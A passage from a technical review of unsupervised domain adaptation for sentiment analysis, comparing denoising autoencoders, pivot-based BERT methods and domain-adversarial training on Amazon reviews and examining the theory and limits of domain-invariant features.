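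The supervised network on the 22 domains had a hidden layer of 5,000 units, the same size as an SDA layer, but learned only from source labels. It beat the baseline by 0.6 points, while one layer of SDA beat the baseline by 3.0. Nonlinearity alone therefore explains at most about a fifth of the gain, assuming that the network's different activation function (tanh instead of a rectifier) made little difference. On the balanced set, such networks transferred worse than the linear baseline, which Glorot and colleagues attribute to the small number of training reviews.

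A transductive support vector machine uses unlabelled reviews without learning features. It looks for a boundary that passes through regions with few reviews of any kind. SDA beat it on the balanced set, so how a method uses unlabelled reviews matters, though the two methods may not have had equal amounts of text. The support vector machine had the 4,800 training reviews from the other three domains, while SDA learned from all the available domains and could also draw on the separate unlabelled reviews.

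Chen and colleagues also tested principal components learned from all the labelled and unlabelled reviews. These were quick to compute but transferred much less well than denoising features, which suggests that compressing the correlations between words is not enough for good transfer. The comparison slightly favours mSDA, however, because its classifier also received the raw words, while the classifier using principal components received only the compressed vector.

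Even when the autoencoder learned from only the source and target domains of each task, it beat the transductive machine. It improved further when it learned from all four domains, but this comparison doesn't show whether the gain came from more text or from more kinds of text.

Chen and colleagues may also have trained the feature learner on the test reviews, without their labels. They trained mSDA on 27,677 documents, exactly the total number of labelled and unlabelled reviews in the balanced set. Unsupervised domain adaptation allows this, because a shop can collect the reviews it wants to classify before training. But the measured error may be slightly lower than the error on reviews that arrive after training.

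### The gain in transfer and the gain within a domain

Glorot and colleagues compared the two gains by plotting each method's transfer ratio Q on the 22 domains against its in-domain ratio I. Three layers of SDA lowered Q more than they lowered I, and Glorot and colleagues concluded that the representation was "truly tailored to domain adaptation".

The difference between the two ratios has a simple meaning. Each domain is the target equally often, so Q − I is the average of

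[e(S,T) − e(T,T)] / e_b(T,T),

which is the target drop as a fraction of the baseline's in-domain error. If Q falls by more than I, this fraction shrinks. The plot is therefore better evidence of a smaller target drop than the negative transfer losses on the balanced set.

But features that are equally useful in every setting would produce the same pattern. Suppose the baseline has Q = 1.6 and I = 1, and new features remove 20% of the errors in every setting. Q then falls by 0.32, to 1.28, and I by only 0.2, to 0.8. The target drop shrinks from 0.6 to 0.48 of the baseline error, although the features do nothing special for transfer. Showing that features are tailored to adaptation would require a larger percentage reduction in Q than in I.

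### Weaknesses of the comparison

The 2011 results for spectral feature alignment and structural correspondence learning came from the original papers. Those experiments used the full vocabulary and different random splits of the same size, while SDA used the 5,000 most frequent terms. Glorot and colleagues say the choice of split makes little difference. Chen and colleagues reran structural correspondence learning with its authors' code, and it still performed worse than SDA.

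Both SDA and mSDA improved when Chen and colleagues raised the vocabulary limit from 5,000 to 30,000 terms. They still divided each method's error by that of the baseline with 5,000 terms, so the improvement includes any gain a plain classifier would have made from the rarer words.

Glorot and colleagues probably chose their settings using labels from domains that were targets in other tasks. That is unlikely to explain the result, because Chen and colleagues tuned SDA on source labels alone and still measured a 25% reduction across 380 tasks.

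In the full collection, the class proportions also change between domains. For example, 37.77% of software reviews are negative, compared with 8.33% of music reviews. Correcting for this label shift when training on software reviews and testing on music reviews would mean weighting negative software reviews by 8.33/37.77 ≈ 0.22 and positive ones by 91.67/62.23 ≈ 1.47. The experiments did not include this correction, so the measured error combines the effects of unfamiliar words and mismatched class proportions.

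### Later reruns

Ziser and Reichart noted that differences in preprocessing, data splits and classifiers made published numbers hard to compare, so they ran several methods under the same conditions on the 12 tasks. As before, mSDA did better than structural correspondence learning, and both did better than no adaptation. But mSDA lowered the mean error only from 26.9% to 24.1%, a reduction of about 10%, whereas Glorot and colleagues had found a 31% reduction for SDA.

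Their set-up differed in several ways that could explain this. mSDA learned from only the source and target instead of all four domains. They tried corruption rates no higher than 0.5, although SDA had usually worked best at 0.8. They tested on all 2,000 labelled reviews of the target, and they used a release of the data in which most unlabelled reviews are positive. So the size of the gain in the original experiments seems to depend a lot on the set-up.

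Barnes, Klinger and Schulte im Walde (2018), in *Projecting Embeddings for Domain Adaptation*, report 24 accuracies for mSDA and for no adaptation on the Amazon tasks. All 24 match those of Ziser and Reichart to the last digit, although the paper describes different settings for mSDA, including 30,000 terms and higher corruption rates. I would not count them as independent evidence.

Their tests on tweets are new, and mSDA did badly on them. They trained classifiers on each of the four product categories and applied them to two sets of tweets. They scored the classifiers by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages the results over the classes. The mean over the eight tasks was 59.0 without adaptation and 49.9 with mSDA. mSDA improved the score on only two tasks, both with kitchen appliances as the source. It labelled almost everything positive, missing between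 86% and 98% of the negative tweets.

Barnes and colleagues suspect that large differences between the domains were the cause. Their tweets averaged 17 features, compared with 76 for the reviews, which leaves less text for inferring missing words. But length cannot be the whole explanation, because when Ziser and Reichart applied the same kind of classifier to single sentences from blogs, mSDA raised accuracy from 65.2% to 71.7%, a larger gain than on the product reviews.

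### Pivot-based successors

In the rerun by Ziser and Reichart, their own pivot autoencoder with fixed word vectors performed best, with a mean error of 21.9% and the lowest error on nine of the 12 tasks. It beat mSDA only on positive reviews. mSDA was more accurate on negative reviews, which accuracy averaged over both classes does not show. Ziser and Reichart suggest that their method learned more from the unlabelled reviews, which were mostly positive.

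In *PERL*, Ben-David, Rabinovitz and Reichart (2020) combined pivots with BERT, a language model already trained on a large general text collection. (Eyal Ben-David, not the Shai Ben-David of the error bound.) They hid words in unlabelled source and target reviews and trained BERT to recover the hidden pivots. They then froze the network and trained a small classifier on its outputs, using source labels. In a variant called R-PERL, the output weights for each pivot come from BERT's word vectors.

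In *A Two-Stage Framework with Self-Supervised Distillation for Cross-Domain Text Classification* (2023), Feng, Li and colleagues reported the largest improvement. They started from RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, and trained the whole network on source labels. They also trained it to give the same prediction on target reviews when some words were hidden, so that it would learn from words like "upgradeable", which is praise for electronics but means nothing for DVDs.

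| Experiment | Method | Mean error on the 12 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ziser and Reichart | No adaptation | 26.9% |
| | Structural correspondence learning | 25.7% |
| | mSDA | 24.1% |
| | Pivot autoencoder with word vectors | 21.9% |
| Ben-David, Rabinovitz and Reichart | BERT, no further unlabelled training | 19.8% |
| | Pivot-based language model (2018) | 19.3% |
| | Hierarchical attention network (2018) | 17.7% |
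| | BERT, further trained on unlabelled reviews | 15.9% |
| | PERL | 13.1% |
| | R-PERL | 12.5% |
| Feng and colleagues | RoBERTa, two-stage training | 5.8% |

Only rows from the same experiment are comparable. SDA's 16.7% from 2011 would beat frozen BERT and both 2018 methods, but that more likely reflects smaller test sets, different unlabelled data and different tuning than a better method. The drop from 12.5% to 5.8% also involves a better pretrained model and a classifier trained together with the network, so only part of it can come from the new adaptation method. Feng and colleagues report a 1.03-point improvement over the best earlier result.

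The benchmark ranking also transfers poorly to other domains. When Ben-David, Rabinovitz and Reichart adapted models between product and movie reviews, the pivot-based language model reached 69.0% accuracy, compared with 74.2% for BERT without adaptation. Between product and airline reviews, the hierarchical attention network scored below BERT. R-PERL still had the highest average in both cases.

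Some methods are also much more sensitive to their settings than others. On the electronics-to-DVDs task, the accuracy of the hierarchical attention network ranged from 53.9% to 81.1% across 27 configurations, while PERL's stayed between 84.4% and 86.0%. A developer without target labels cannot be sure of picking a good configuration, so PERL's narrow range matters nearly as much as its higher average.

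The same experiments suggest that most of R-PERL's improvement over BERT came from better features in general, not from an advantage specific to transfer. With 1,600 training reviews of electronics or kitchen appliances, the mean error on movie reviews was 28.6% for BERT and 17.5% for R-PERL, a gain of 11.1 points. With 2,000 labelled movie reviews for training, the errors were 22.1% and 14.7%, a gain of 7.4 points, or two thirds of the transfer gain. The target drop therefore fell from 6.5 points with BERT to 2.8 with R-PERL. With 1,000 labelled movie reviews, the in-domain gain was 9.6 points, or 86% of the transfer gain. These comparisons are rough because the test sets differed.

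### The benchmark in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the balanced set. *Unsupervised Robust Domain Adaptation* (2025) uses it alongside several image benchmarks to test whether adapted models withstand deliberately altered inputs. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) trains on three categories and tests on the fourth. The 2,000 target test reviews also serve as the unlabelled training data.

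When error is near 6%, adaptation methods are hard to tell apart, and recent comparisons on other review data suggest that shifts between kinds of review have become a small problem. In *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification* (2026), RoBERTa trained on Amazon reviews scored an F1 of 0.909 on IMDb movie reviews, compared with 0.933 when trained on IMDb labels. In the other direction, the drop was 1.6 points. On tweets, the model trained on Amazon reviews scored 0.710, nearly 15 points below the 0.856 of the model trained on tweets.

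Tran, Lahni and colleagues (2026), in *Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?*, asked whether adaptation still helps when the features come from a large pretrained model. They froze the models, trained a small network on Yelp and Amazon reviews, and tested it on sentences from movie reviews. For each model, macro-F1 varied by at most 0.006 across six combinations of adaptation methods, and plain training on source labels was best or tied for best.

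On financial news, adaptation seemed to help the smallest model, raising its macro-F1 from 0.309 to 0.637. That test had only 93 examples, 61% of them positive, and always answering "positive" would score about 0.38, higher than the unadapted model. The largest model averaged 0.421 without adaptation but scored 0.944 in another run, which had first adapted to movie reviews. These results are too unstable to show much about when adaptation works.

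Tran and colleagues also warn that large models may have seen the test examples during pretraining, so a high score may partly reflect memorization. They raise this about the movie and financial data, but it also applies to the Amazon reviews, which have been public since 2007. New collections avoid some of this problem. *RoIt-XMASA* (2026) introduces Romanian and Italian reviews of books, movies and music. The best open language model tested reached an F1 of only 62.89% on the Italian reviews, even after further training on unlabelled text from the target domains.

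## Features trained to hide the domain

Denoising autoencoders learn to restore deleted words, and nothing in that objective makes book reviews and kitchen reviews look alike in feature space. The bound on target error seems to recommend training for exactly that. The argument goes:

1. The target error is at most the source error plus half the HΔH-divergence plus the ideal joint error λ.
2. Source labels are enough to lower the source error, and unlabelled inputs from both domains are enough to lower the divergence.
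3. λ is small.
4. Therefore the target error is small.

Step 1 is a theorem, step 2 is engineering, and step 3 is an assumption about target labels. Those labels are unavailable in unsupervised adaptation, and the training in step 2 can make the assumption false.

### Domain-adversarial training

Ajakan, Germain and colleagues (2014), in *Domain-Adversarial Neural Networks*, turned step 2 into a training objective, and Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, extended it to deep networks. In this method, called DANN, a feature extractor turns the input into a vector, a label predictor predicts the label from that vector, and a domain classifier predicts from the same vector whether the input came from the source or target domain.

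Let L_y be the label loss, which is −log of the probability that the network gives the correct label, and let L_d be the same loss for the correct domain. With n source examples, n′ target examples and a weight γ, the objective is

E = (1/n) Σ_source L_y − γ [(1/n) Σ_source L_d + (1/n′) Σ_target L_d].

The feature extractor and the label predictor minimize E, while the domain classifier maximizes it by minimizing its own loss. If the features contain no trace of the domain, the best domain classifier outputs 0.5 for every example. Each L_d is then ln 2, or about 0.69, and the bracket reaches about 1.39, the highest value possible with the best domain classifier.

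Standard software for training networks only minimizes, so Ganin and colleagues put a gradient reversal layer between the feature extractor and the domain classifier. The layer leaves the features unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −1 in the backward pass. Suppose the domain classifier gives a kitchen review a 0.9 probability of being from the target domain, mostly because of the word "saucepan". The update to the domain classifier raises that probability. The reversed gradient changes the extractor so that the same classifier would give a lower one, for example by shrinking the extractor's weights on "saucepan". A word like "good" tends to keep its weights because they help reduce the label loss.

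Early in training, the domain classifier is nearly useless and its gradient is mostly noise, so in the image experiments γ follows the schedule 2/(1 + e^(−10p)) − 1, where p is the fraction of training completed. It starts at 0 and reaches 0.46 a tenth of the way through training and 0.99 halfway through. Ganin and colleagues also ask for a domain classifier at least as flexible as the label predictor, because the bound concerns differences between the domains that the label predictor could exploit.

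The first demonstration uses two interlocking half-moons of points in the plane, one for each label. The target data form the same pattern, rotated by 35 degrees. A plain network with 15 hidden units classifies the source well but gets some of the target wrong. When trained with the reversed gradient, the same network classifies both domains perfectly, and its domain classifier fails to separate them.

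### Results on the reviews

The 2014 and 2015 papers both test the one-hidden-layer version on the balanced Amazon set, with 2,000 labelled source reviews, 2,000 unlabelled target reviews and between 3,000 and 6,000 test reviews for each of the 12 tasks. They compare it with a linear support vector machine and with a plain network that differs from DANN only in having no domain classifier. These are the mean error rates over the 12 tasks:

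| Input features | Experiment | Support vector machine | Plain network | DANN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw words | Ajakan and colleagues | 24.4% | 23.7% | 23.4% |
| Raw words | Ganin and colleagues | 24.0% | 23.9% | 23.7% |
| mSDA | Ajakan and colleagues | 19.8% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| mSDA | Ganin and colleagues | 19.8% | 19.7% | 18.7% |

Training features to hide the domain lowers error by 0.2 to 0.4 points on raw words. mSDA, which doesn't try to hide the domain, lowers it by more than 4 points. Adding DANN on top of mSDA lowers error by about 1 more point. Most of that gain comes from two tasks, books to electronics and DVDs to electronics, which account for 60% of the total gain over the plain network in the 2015 results and about 80% in the 2014 results.

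Ajakan and colleagues chose their settings with 100 labelled target reviews, so their experiment was not strictly unsupervised. Ganin and colleagues used reverse validation instead, which may be why they found a smaller gain on raw words. They report a probability of 0.87 that DANN is better than the plain network on raw words and 0.92 on mSDA features, and conclude that DANN finds representations suited to the target. That conclusion seems fair for mSDA features but too strong for raw words, where nine of the 12 tasks improved but only one by more than half a point.

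DANN lowers the proxy A-distance, as it was designed to. Its features have a lower distance than both the raw words and the features of a plain network of the same size. The mSDA features have a higher distance than the raw words, but DANN reduces it sharply. Some values in the 2014 paper are below 0.5, which means that a linear domain classifier was wrong more than 37.5% of the time.

Ganin and colleagues suggest that the lower distance might explain DANN's gain over mSDA. If so, a large fall in distance produced only a small fall in error. The largest fall in error in the table came with a rise in distance, which they also noticed, writing that mSDA "seems to contradict" the theory.

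DANN became known for its results on images. When the source was synthetic pictures of numbers and the target was photographs of house numbers, it closed almost 80% of the accuracy gap between a network trained on source labels and one trained on target labels. But it failed when the source was handwritten digits instead.

### Perfect alignment with the labels reversed

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, gave an example where steps 1 and 2 succeed completely but the classifier misclassifies every target point. The source is uniform on [−1, 0], with label 1 above −1/2 and label 0 below. The target is uniform on [1, 2], with label 1 below 3/2 and label 0 above. A classifier that outputs 1 between −1/2 and 3/2 and 0 elsewhere is correct on both domains, so λ is 0 for any hypothesis class that contains it.

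Now take the feature map φ that adds 1 to negative numbers and subtracts 1 from positive ones. Both domains become uniform on [0, 1], so no classifier of any kind can tell them apart. But the source now has label 1 above 1/2, and the target has label 1 below 1/2. The source input −0.3 and the target input 1.7 both map to 0.7, and their labels differ. Whatever a classifier says about a point in [0, 1], it is right in one domain and wrong in the other, so for every h

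ε_S(h∘φ) + ε_T(h∘φ) = 1.

A classifier with 2% source error has 98% target error. The theorem still holds, because λ has risen from 0 to 1 and the bound is 0.02 + 0 + 1 = 1.02. Without the alignment, the rule that outputs 1 above −1/2 would have had 50% target error.

A second map aligns the domains just as well. It adds 1 to the source inputs as before, but sends each target input x to 2 − x. The target is again uniform on [0, 1], its labels now match those of the source, and a threshold at 1/2 is right everywhere. Both maps reach zero source error and zero divergence, so training on these two quantities alone does not favor the second map. For reviews, the first map would align positive kitchen reviews with negative book reviews. If anything prevents this in practice, it is that the domains share words such as "good" and that the network treats similar inputs similarly, neither of which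 is part of the objective.

*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) reaches the same conclusion with an example in which a network could use either of two features. Applied to reviews, suppose each has a length and an amount of praise, and the label depends only on the praise. Satisfied readers write short reviews and unhappy readers write long ones, while kitchen customers do the reverse. Length has the same distribution in both domains, and so does praise. A network that keeps only length can have zero source error and zero divergence but 100% target error, while one that keeps only praise has zero for all three. A perfect invariant feature exists, but the available data are not enough to identify it.

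### The cost of unequal class proportions

Alignment can also do harm when it doesn't reverse anything. If the features have exactly the same distribution in both domains, a classifier outputs 1 equally often in both. Call that frequency q, and let π_S and π_T be the true proportions of positive examples. A classifier's share of positive outputs can differ from the true share only through mistakes, so the source error is at least |q − π_S| and the target error at least |q − π_T|. Adding them gives

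ε_S + ε_T ≥ |π_S − π_T|.

In the full Amazon collection, 8.33% of music reviews and 37.77% of software reviews are negative. With perfectly invariant features, a classifier's error rates on music and software must add up to at least 29.4 points, so one with 5% error on music would have at least 24.4% error on software. Always answering "positive" gives 37.8% error on software.

Imperfect alignment relaxes the limit. The frequencies of positive outputs can then differ between the domains, by at most half the H-divergence of the features, so

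ε_S + ε_T ≥ |π_S − π_T| − ½ d_H(φ(S), φ(T)).

If the two errors add up to 10 points in the music and software example, half the divergence must be at least 19.4 points, so some classifier in H can tell the domains apart with at most 40.3% error. Good features for this pair have to reveal something about the domain, because complaints are more frequent in one domain than in the other.

Zhao and colleagues prove a more general version, which depends on the feature distributions themselves and not on a class of classifiers. Let d_JS be the Jensen–Shannon distance, the square root of a symmetric divergence that is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions without overlap. If the label distributions Y_S and Y_T are at least as far apart as the feature distributions Z_S and Z_T, then

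ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ [d_JS(Y_S, Y_T) − d_JS(Z_S, Z_T)]².

With invariant features, this bound gives only 4.7 points for music and software. For two classes and perfect alignment, it cannot exceed half of the simple bound. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound isn't the tightest possible and note that it is 0 in their example on the line, where the errors add up to 1. Both domains in that example are half positive, so the simple bound is also 0. Equal class proportions therefore do not show that an alignment is harmless. Zhao and colleagues also show that the limit still holds when each domain has its own learned feature map, since the argument uses only the distributions of the features.

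To see whether this matters in training, they ran DANN on four transfers between three collections of digit images whose class proportions differ. Target accuracy rose quickly, in fewer than ten iterations, then declined gradually while source accuracy kept improving. The lower bound suggests that too much alignment would cause such a decline, but the runs do not isolate the cause because the collections differ in much besides their class proportions. Whatever the cause, a developer without target labels sees only the source accuracy, which does not show when target accuracy has peaked.

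### What no algorithm can guarantee

One might hope that a cleverer method could avoid these failures, perhaps by using covariate shift. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, show that it cannot in general. (Shai Ben-David also co-wrote the error bound.) They consider any learner, however it works, that receives labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples, and ask which of these assumptions guarantee a good result:

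- covariate shift;
- a small HΔH-divergence;
- a small λ.

The upper bound shows that a small divergence and a small λ are sufficient together. The two theorems show that covariate shift cannot replace either condition. In each case, there are source and target distributions such that, for any learner and any number of samples, some labelling rule satisfies the assumptions but gives the learner at least 50% target error with probability at least 1/2.

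A learner can fail on the target even under covariate shift with a small divergence. Suppose 2,000 points are evenly spaced on a line and the classifiers are thresholds. The odd-numbered points form the source, all with label 0, and the even-numbered points form the target. Any interval contains almost equal shares of the two sets, so half the HΔH-divergence is about 0.001. Covariate shift holds because no input occurs in both domains. The learner's data are the same whether the target labels are all 0 or all 1. Its target errors in the two cases add up to 1, so in one of them it is wrong on at least half of the target. If the target labels are all 1, λ is nearly 1, but the learner cannot detect this from its data.

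The other theorem covers the case where λ is small but the domains differ, and the examples behind it involve reweighting. The source is uniform on [0, 1], with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere. The target is uniform on [0.9, 1]. The classifiers output 1 below a threshold and 0 above it. The best threshold for the source is 0.7, which misclassifies only the top tenth of the interval. Reweighting the source to resemble the target leaves only the points above 0.9, which all have label 1, and moves the threshold to 1.

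| True labels of the target | Target error, plain source training | Target error, reweighted |
|---|---|---|
| All 1 | 100% | 0% |
| All 0 | 0% | 100% |

The learner again receives the same data in both rows. The ideal joint error λ is 0.2 in the first row and 0.1 in the second, so it does not indicate the difference either.

The second row breaks covariate shift, which reweighting assumes. The theorem's proof avoids this problem by interleaving source and target points above 0.9, as in the example with odd and even points. No input then occurs in both domains, so covariate shift holds in both rows. True importance weights no longer exist, because the overlap condition fails. But Ben-David, Luu and colleagues analyse the reweighting method of Mansour and colleagues, which only makes the source sample resemble the target as far as the classifiers can distinguish them, and thresholds cannot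 distinguish odd points from even ones.

These theorems describe worst cases. Real labels rarely flip between neighbouring inputs, and a learner that could rely on this would do well on interleaved points. Johansson and colleagues mention later work that gives guarantees for nearest-neighbour methods under overlap and a similar assumption. But the theorems do show that the argument for hiding the domain depends on assuming that λ is small. Even with perfect alignment and covariate shift in the raw inputs, no amount of unlabelled data can establish this.

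### Information that the features discard

Covariate shift may hold for the raw inputs but fail for the features. Suppose the word "quiet" is praise in 90% of the appliance reviews that contain it and 40% of the novel reviews that contain it, in both the source and the target. Of the reviews with "quiet", 80% are about novels in the source and 10% in the target, and the rest are about appliances. A classifier that sees whole reviews faces pure covariate shift. If a feature map keeps "quiet" but discards the product type, the probability of praise given "quiet" is 50% in the source and 85% in the target.

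0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.50 in the source,

0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.85 in the target.

The same feature vector now has different label distributions in the two domains, and importance weights computed on the features cannot correct that. Johansson and colleagues attribute the difference to φ not being invertible. The label distribution for a feature vector is an average over all the inputs that φ maps to it, and the source and target weight those inputs differently. The two distributions are equal for arbitrary domains only if φ never maps two inputs to the same vector.

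Restricting the classifiers to those that use one particular φ can only lower the HΔH-divergence and can only raise λ. The drop in divergence makes alignment look like progress, but it can hide a rise in λ.

Johansson and colleagues also object that requiring invariance is too strict. If the source covers everything in the target, methods such as importance weighting can learn consistently even when the proportions differ. Yet a standard distance between distributions can be larger for such a pair than for a pair whose target lies partly outside the source, as they illustrate with an example of each. They propose a measure that counts only the regions where the source density is below a threshold and the target density is at least as high. In their two examples, it is 0 for the covered target and 0.33 for the other.

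Forcing the feature distributions to match can introduce errors when the domains differ only in their class proportions. Suppose that the source reviews are half positive, the target reviews are 90% positive, and the features separate the classes perfectly. A classifier trained on source labels then makes no mistakes in either domain. Matching the distributions would map some positive target reviews onto negative source reviews, and by the simple bound the source and target error rates would add up to at least 40 percentage points.

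### Proposed repairs

One response is to align the domains class by class, so that positive target reviews have to match positive source reviews. With true labels, this would prevent both the reversal on the line and the damage from unequal proportions. Target labels are missing, so methods use predicted ones. The conditional domain-adversarial network (CDAN), for example, gives its domain classifier the features together with the network's own class predictions. This doesn't help in the example on the line, because the classifier calls everything above 1/2 positive in both domains. The predicted classes therefore line up perfectly even though every target prediction is wrong. Class-wise alignment helps when the first target predictions are mostly right, but reinforces the errors when they are mostly wrong.

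Another reply is to correct the class proportions before aligning the features. A shop that trains on music reviews and expects software reviews could reweight the two classes, as under label shift. The weighted source then has the same share of complaints as the target, and the simple lower bound drops to 0. Zhao and colleagues similarly recommend aligning the label distributions, but leave open when this is possible without target labels. Label-shift methods can estimate the target proportions only if the inputs within each class have the same distribution in both domains, which is not true of music and software reviews.

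The least ambitious response is to align less, by using a smaller γ, stopping earlier, or penalizing only where the target leaves the region that the source covers. On the reviews, Ajakan, Ganin, and their colleagues tried nine values of γ from 0.01 to 1 and most often chose about 0.31 for raw words. The right amount of alignment depends on the class proportions and on λ, so choosing it raises again the problem of selecting settings without target labels.

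### Evidence from modern networks

*Simulations of Common Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Algorithms for Image Classification* (2025) reports the most favourable recent results. It tests adaptation methods on Modern Office-31, which contains images from an online shop, a webcam, a digital camera and a synthetic source. Across the 12 transfers, DANN scored 9.4 points higher than ResNet-50, a standard image network, without adaptation. This was the largest gain of any method, including several newer ones. Deep CORAL, which matches the correlations between features, gained 0.4 points. These gains are based on the highest test accuracy that each method reached on the target, a practice called oracle selection. If target accuracy peaks and then declines, as in the digit runs of Zhao and colleagues, reporting the maximum hides the decline. Without oracle selection, Ericsson and colleagues had found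 a gain of less than 3 points.

*Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Kim, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tests the same methods on two kinds of shift. The first is between digit collections, with 100 or 10 unlabelled target images per class. The second uses data with misleading cues, such as the water that usually appears behind water birds. The table shows target accuracy in percent.

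| Transfer | No adaptation | DANN | CDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers to handwritten digits, 100 per class | 59.6 | 66.0 | 63.4 |
| The same, 10 per class | 59.6 | 61.2 | 56.9 |
| Handwritten digits to postal digits, 100 per class | 63.4 | 82.0 | 80.8 |
| The same, 10 per class | 63.4 | 74.3 | 62.0 |
| Postal digits to handwritten digits, 100 per class | 60.4 | 74.8 | 58.3 |
| The same, 10 per class | 60.4 | 51.1 | 54.8 |
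| Waterbirds | 48.4 | 35.8 | 46.2 |
| CelebA (faces) | 35.5 | 23.5 | 24.6 |
| Coloured digits | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

With 100 images per class, DANN improved all three digit transfers, by 6 to 19 points. With ten, it made one of them worse. On the birds and the faces, where the network was a ResNet-50, it lost about 12 points. Aligning by predicted class, as CDAN does, made little difference on the faces and recovered most of the loss on the birds, but it still did no better than using the network without adaptation.

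Kim and colleagues explain the losses by saying that alignment matches misleading attributes, such as background or gender, instead of the relevant ones. The class proportions could also explain the losses. Each data set has four groups, defined by a label and an attribute. The target is a single group, so all its images have the same label, while the source has both labels. If the target's label made up a quarter of the source, perfect alignment and perfect source accuracy would together give a target accuracy of 25%. Invariant features are very poorly suited to this problem, and a developer who sees only unlabelled images would not know they were facing it.

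The comparison deserves some caution because Kim and colleagues were testing their own method, which reached 87.3% on the birds. They also chose every method's settings using ten labelled target images per class. That should have helped the adaptation methods avoid very poor results, but DANN still did worse than plain training.

For text, the gains seem to shrink as the starting features improve. mSDA added 4 points and DANN added only 1 more on top of it, and Tran and colleagues found that adaptation did not help frozen language models on movie reviews. In their ablations, combining DANN with a contrastive loss, which pulls some feature vectors together and pushes others apart, lowered performance for the smaller models. They point out that earlier studies adjusted the whole network during adaptation, so a gain credited to alignment could have come partly from changes to the pretrained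 features. Freezing the network rules out that explanation but also prevents alignment from reshaping those features, so the result is weaker evidence about the original DANN of Ganin and colleagues, which trains the feature extractor itself.

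## Why features that reveal the domain can still transfer

Denoising autoencoders make the domain easier to recognize from the features, whereas domain-adversarial training makes it harder. Glorot and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell apart the domains in each of the six pairs in the balanced Amazon set, and the proxy A-distance was larger with SDA features than with raw words. Chen and colleagues found the same increase with mSDA. Both groups called it surprising because the features transferred better, while the 2006 conclusion of Ben-David and colleagues implied that they should transfer worse.

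### Domain and sentiment in separate features

Chen and colleagues attribute the rise to the training objective, which rewards reconstructing words whether or not they matter for sentiment. For example, mSDA might fill in "dvd player" for a review that mentions "blue ray". The added phrase is weak evidence of the customer's sentiment, but it helps to separate electronics reviews from book reviews.

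That explains why the distance is larger, but not why the larger distance doesn't hurt transfer. Glorot and colleagues suggested that SDA puts information about domain and sentiment into different features. A raw word often carries both. "Thrilling", for example, is praise, but it also suggests that the review is not about kitchenware.

They tested this with support vector machines that penalize the sum of the absolute weights. This penalty sets most weights to exactly zero, so each classifier keeps only the features it needs. Six tasks were to tell two domains apart, one for each pair of domains. Five were sentiment tasks, one for each of the four domains and one for all four together. For every feature, they counted how many tasks of each kind used it. The features used for the two kinds of task overlapped far less with SDA than with raw words.

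The test supports their explanation but doesn't settle it. They show the counts as a colour chart and give no measure of the overlap. The penalty also selects more or less arbitrarily among features that carry nearly the same information, so two near-copies of one SDA feature could be selected for different tasks, making the tasks appear to use separate features.

### The distance does not always rise

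Yang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Semi-supervised representation learning via dual autoencoders for domain adaptation*, measured the distance for an extension of mSDA on four data sets. Their method uses source labels and guessed target labels, so it is not purely unsupervised. It also penalizes differences between the domains' average features, both overall and within each class. The accuracies below are percentages averaged over the tasks in each data set.

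| Data set | Tasks | Raw features | New features | Proxy A-distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 3 | 75.1 | 91.8 | Rose |
| Reuters news | 3 | 61.9 | 92.3 | Fell |
| 20 Newsgroups | 3 | 81.5 | 94.4 | Rose or fell, depending on the task |
| Office-Caltech10 (images) | 6 | 36.3 | 49.5 | Rose or fell, depending on the task |

Accuracy improved on all 15 tasks, whether the distance between the domains rose or fell. On the spam data the distance rose even though the training objective penalized differences between the domains. Yang and colleagues seem to have chosen their settings by target accuracy, so the reported gains are probably too large. Even so, the change in distance did not predict whether the features would help.

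### A large bound is not a large error

The theorem gives only an upper bound on the target error, so a large divergence does not imply a large target error. A small divergence is part of a sufficient condition for transfer, but researchers had been treating it as necessary.

Suppose the two domains are book reviews and kitchen reviews, and half the reviews in each domain are positive. The feature s is +1 or −1 and matches the sentiment of 90% of reviews in each domain. The feature m marks the domain, with a value of 0 for every book review and 1 for every kitchen review.

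A domain classifier that checks whether m exceeds 1/2 never errs, so the proxy A-distance is 2, its maximum. The HΔH-divergence is also 2, because a classifier that always outputs 0 and a classifier that outputs m agree on every book review and disagree on every kitchen review. Now compare this with a representation that keeps only s:

| | Features s and m | Feature s only |
|---|---|---|
| Source error of the rule "positive if s = +1" | 10% | 10% |
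| Proxy A-distance | 2 | 0 |
| Half the HΔH-divergence | 100% | 0% |
| Ideal joint error λ | 20% | 20% |
| Bound on the target error | 130% | 30% |
| Actual target error | 10% | 10% |

The rule is the same in both columns. The bounds differ because one also covers classifiers that put a large weight on m. A classifier that gives m no weight also belongs to the smaller class, where it has a guarantee of 30%. So what matters is whether training on source labels gives m any weight.

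### When source training ignores the marker

Suppose a review's score is w·s + v·m + b, and training minimizes the classification loss plus a penalty on w² + v². Every book review has m = 0, so v doesn't affect the source predictions. Any nonzero v would increase the penalty without reducing the loss, so training sets v to 0. The scores of the kitchen reviews then depend only on s.

Several things can break this:

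- **No penalty.** The source data give no reason to change v, so it keeps whatever value it started with. If w is 2.2 and v happened to start at 3, a kitchen review with s = −1 scores 0.8, and the classifier labels every kitchen review positive. Starting from zero avoids the problem.
- **A penalized intercept.** Suppose the marker is 1 in the source and 0 in the target. It then does the same job as the intercept b in the source. Some software penalizes b too, and the cheapest solution splits the intercept equally between b and v. Kitchen reviews lose v's half. This does no harm if the intercept is near zero, as it is with balanced classes.
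- **A marker that varies in the source.** A few book reviews are about cookbooks and also have m = 1. If 95% of those are positive, against 50% of the others, a lightly regularized logistic regression learns w = ln 9 ≈ 2.2 and v = ln 19 ≈ 2.9. A kitchen review with s = −1 scores 0.7, so again the classifier labels every kitchen review positive. The source error hardly shows it, because cookbooks are rare.
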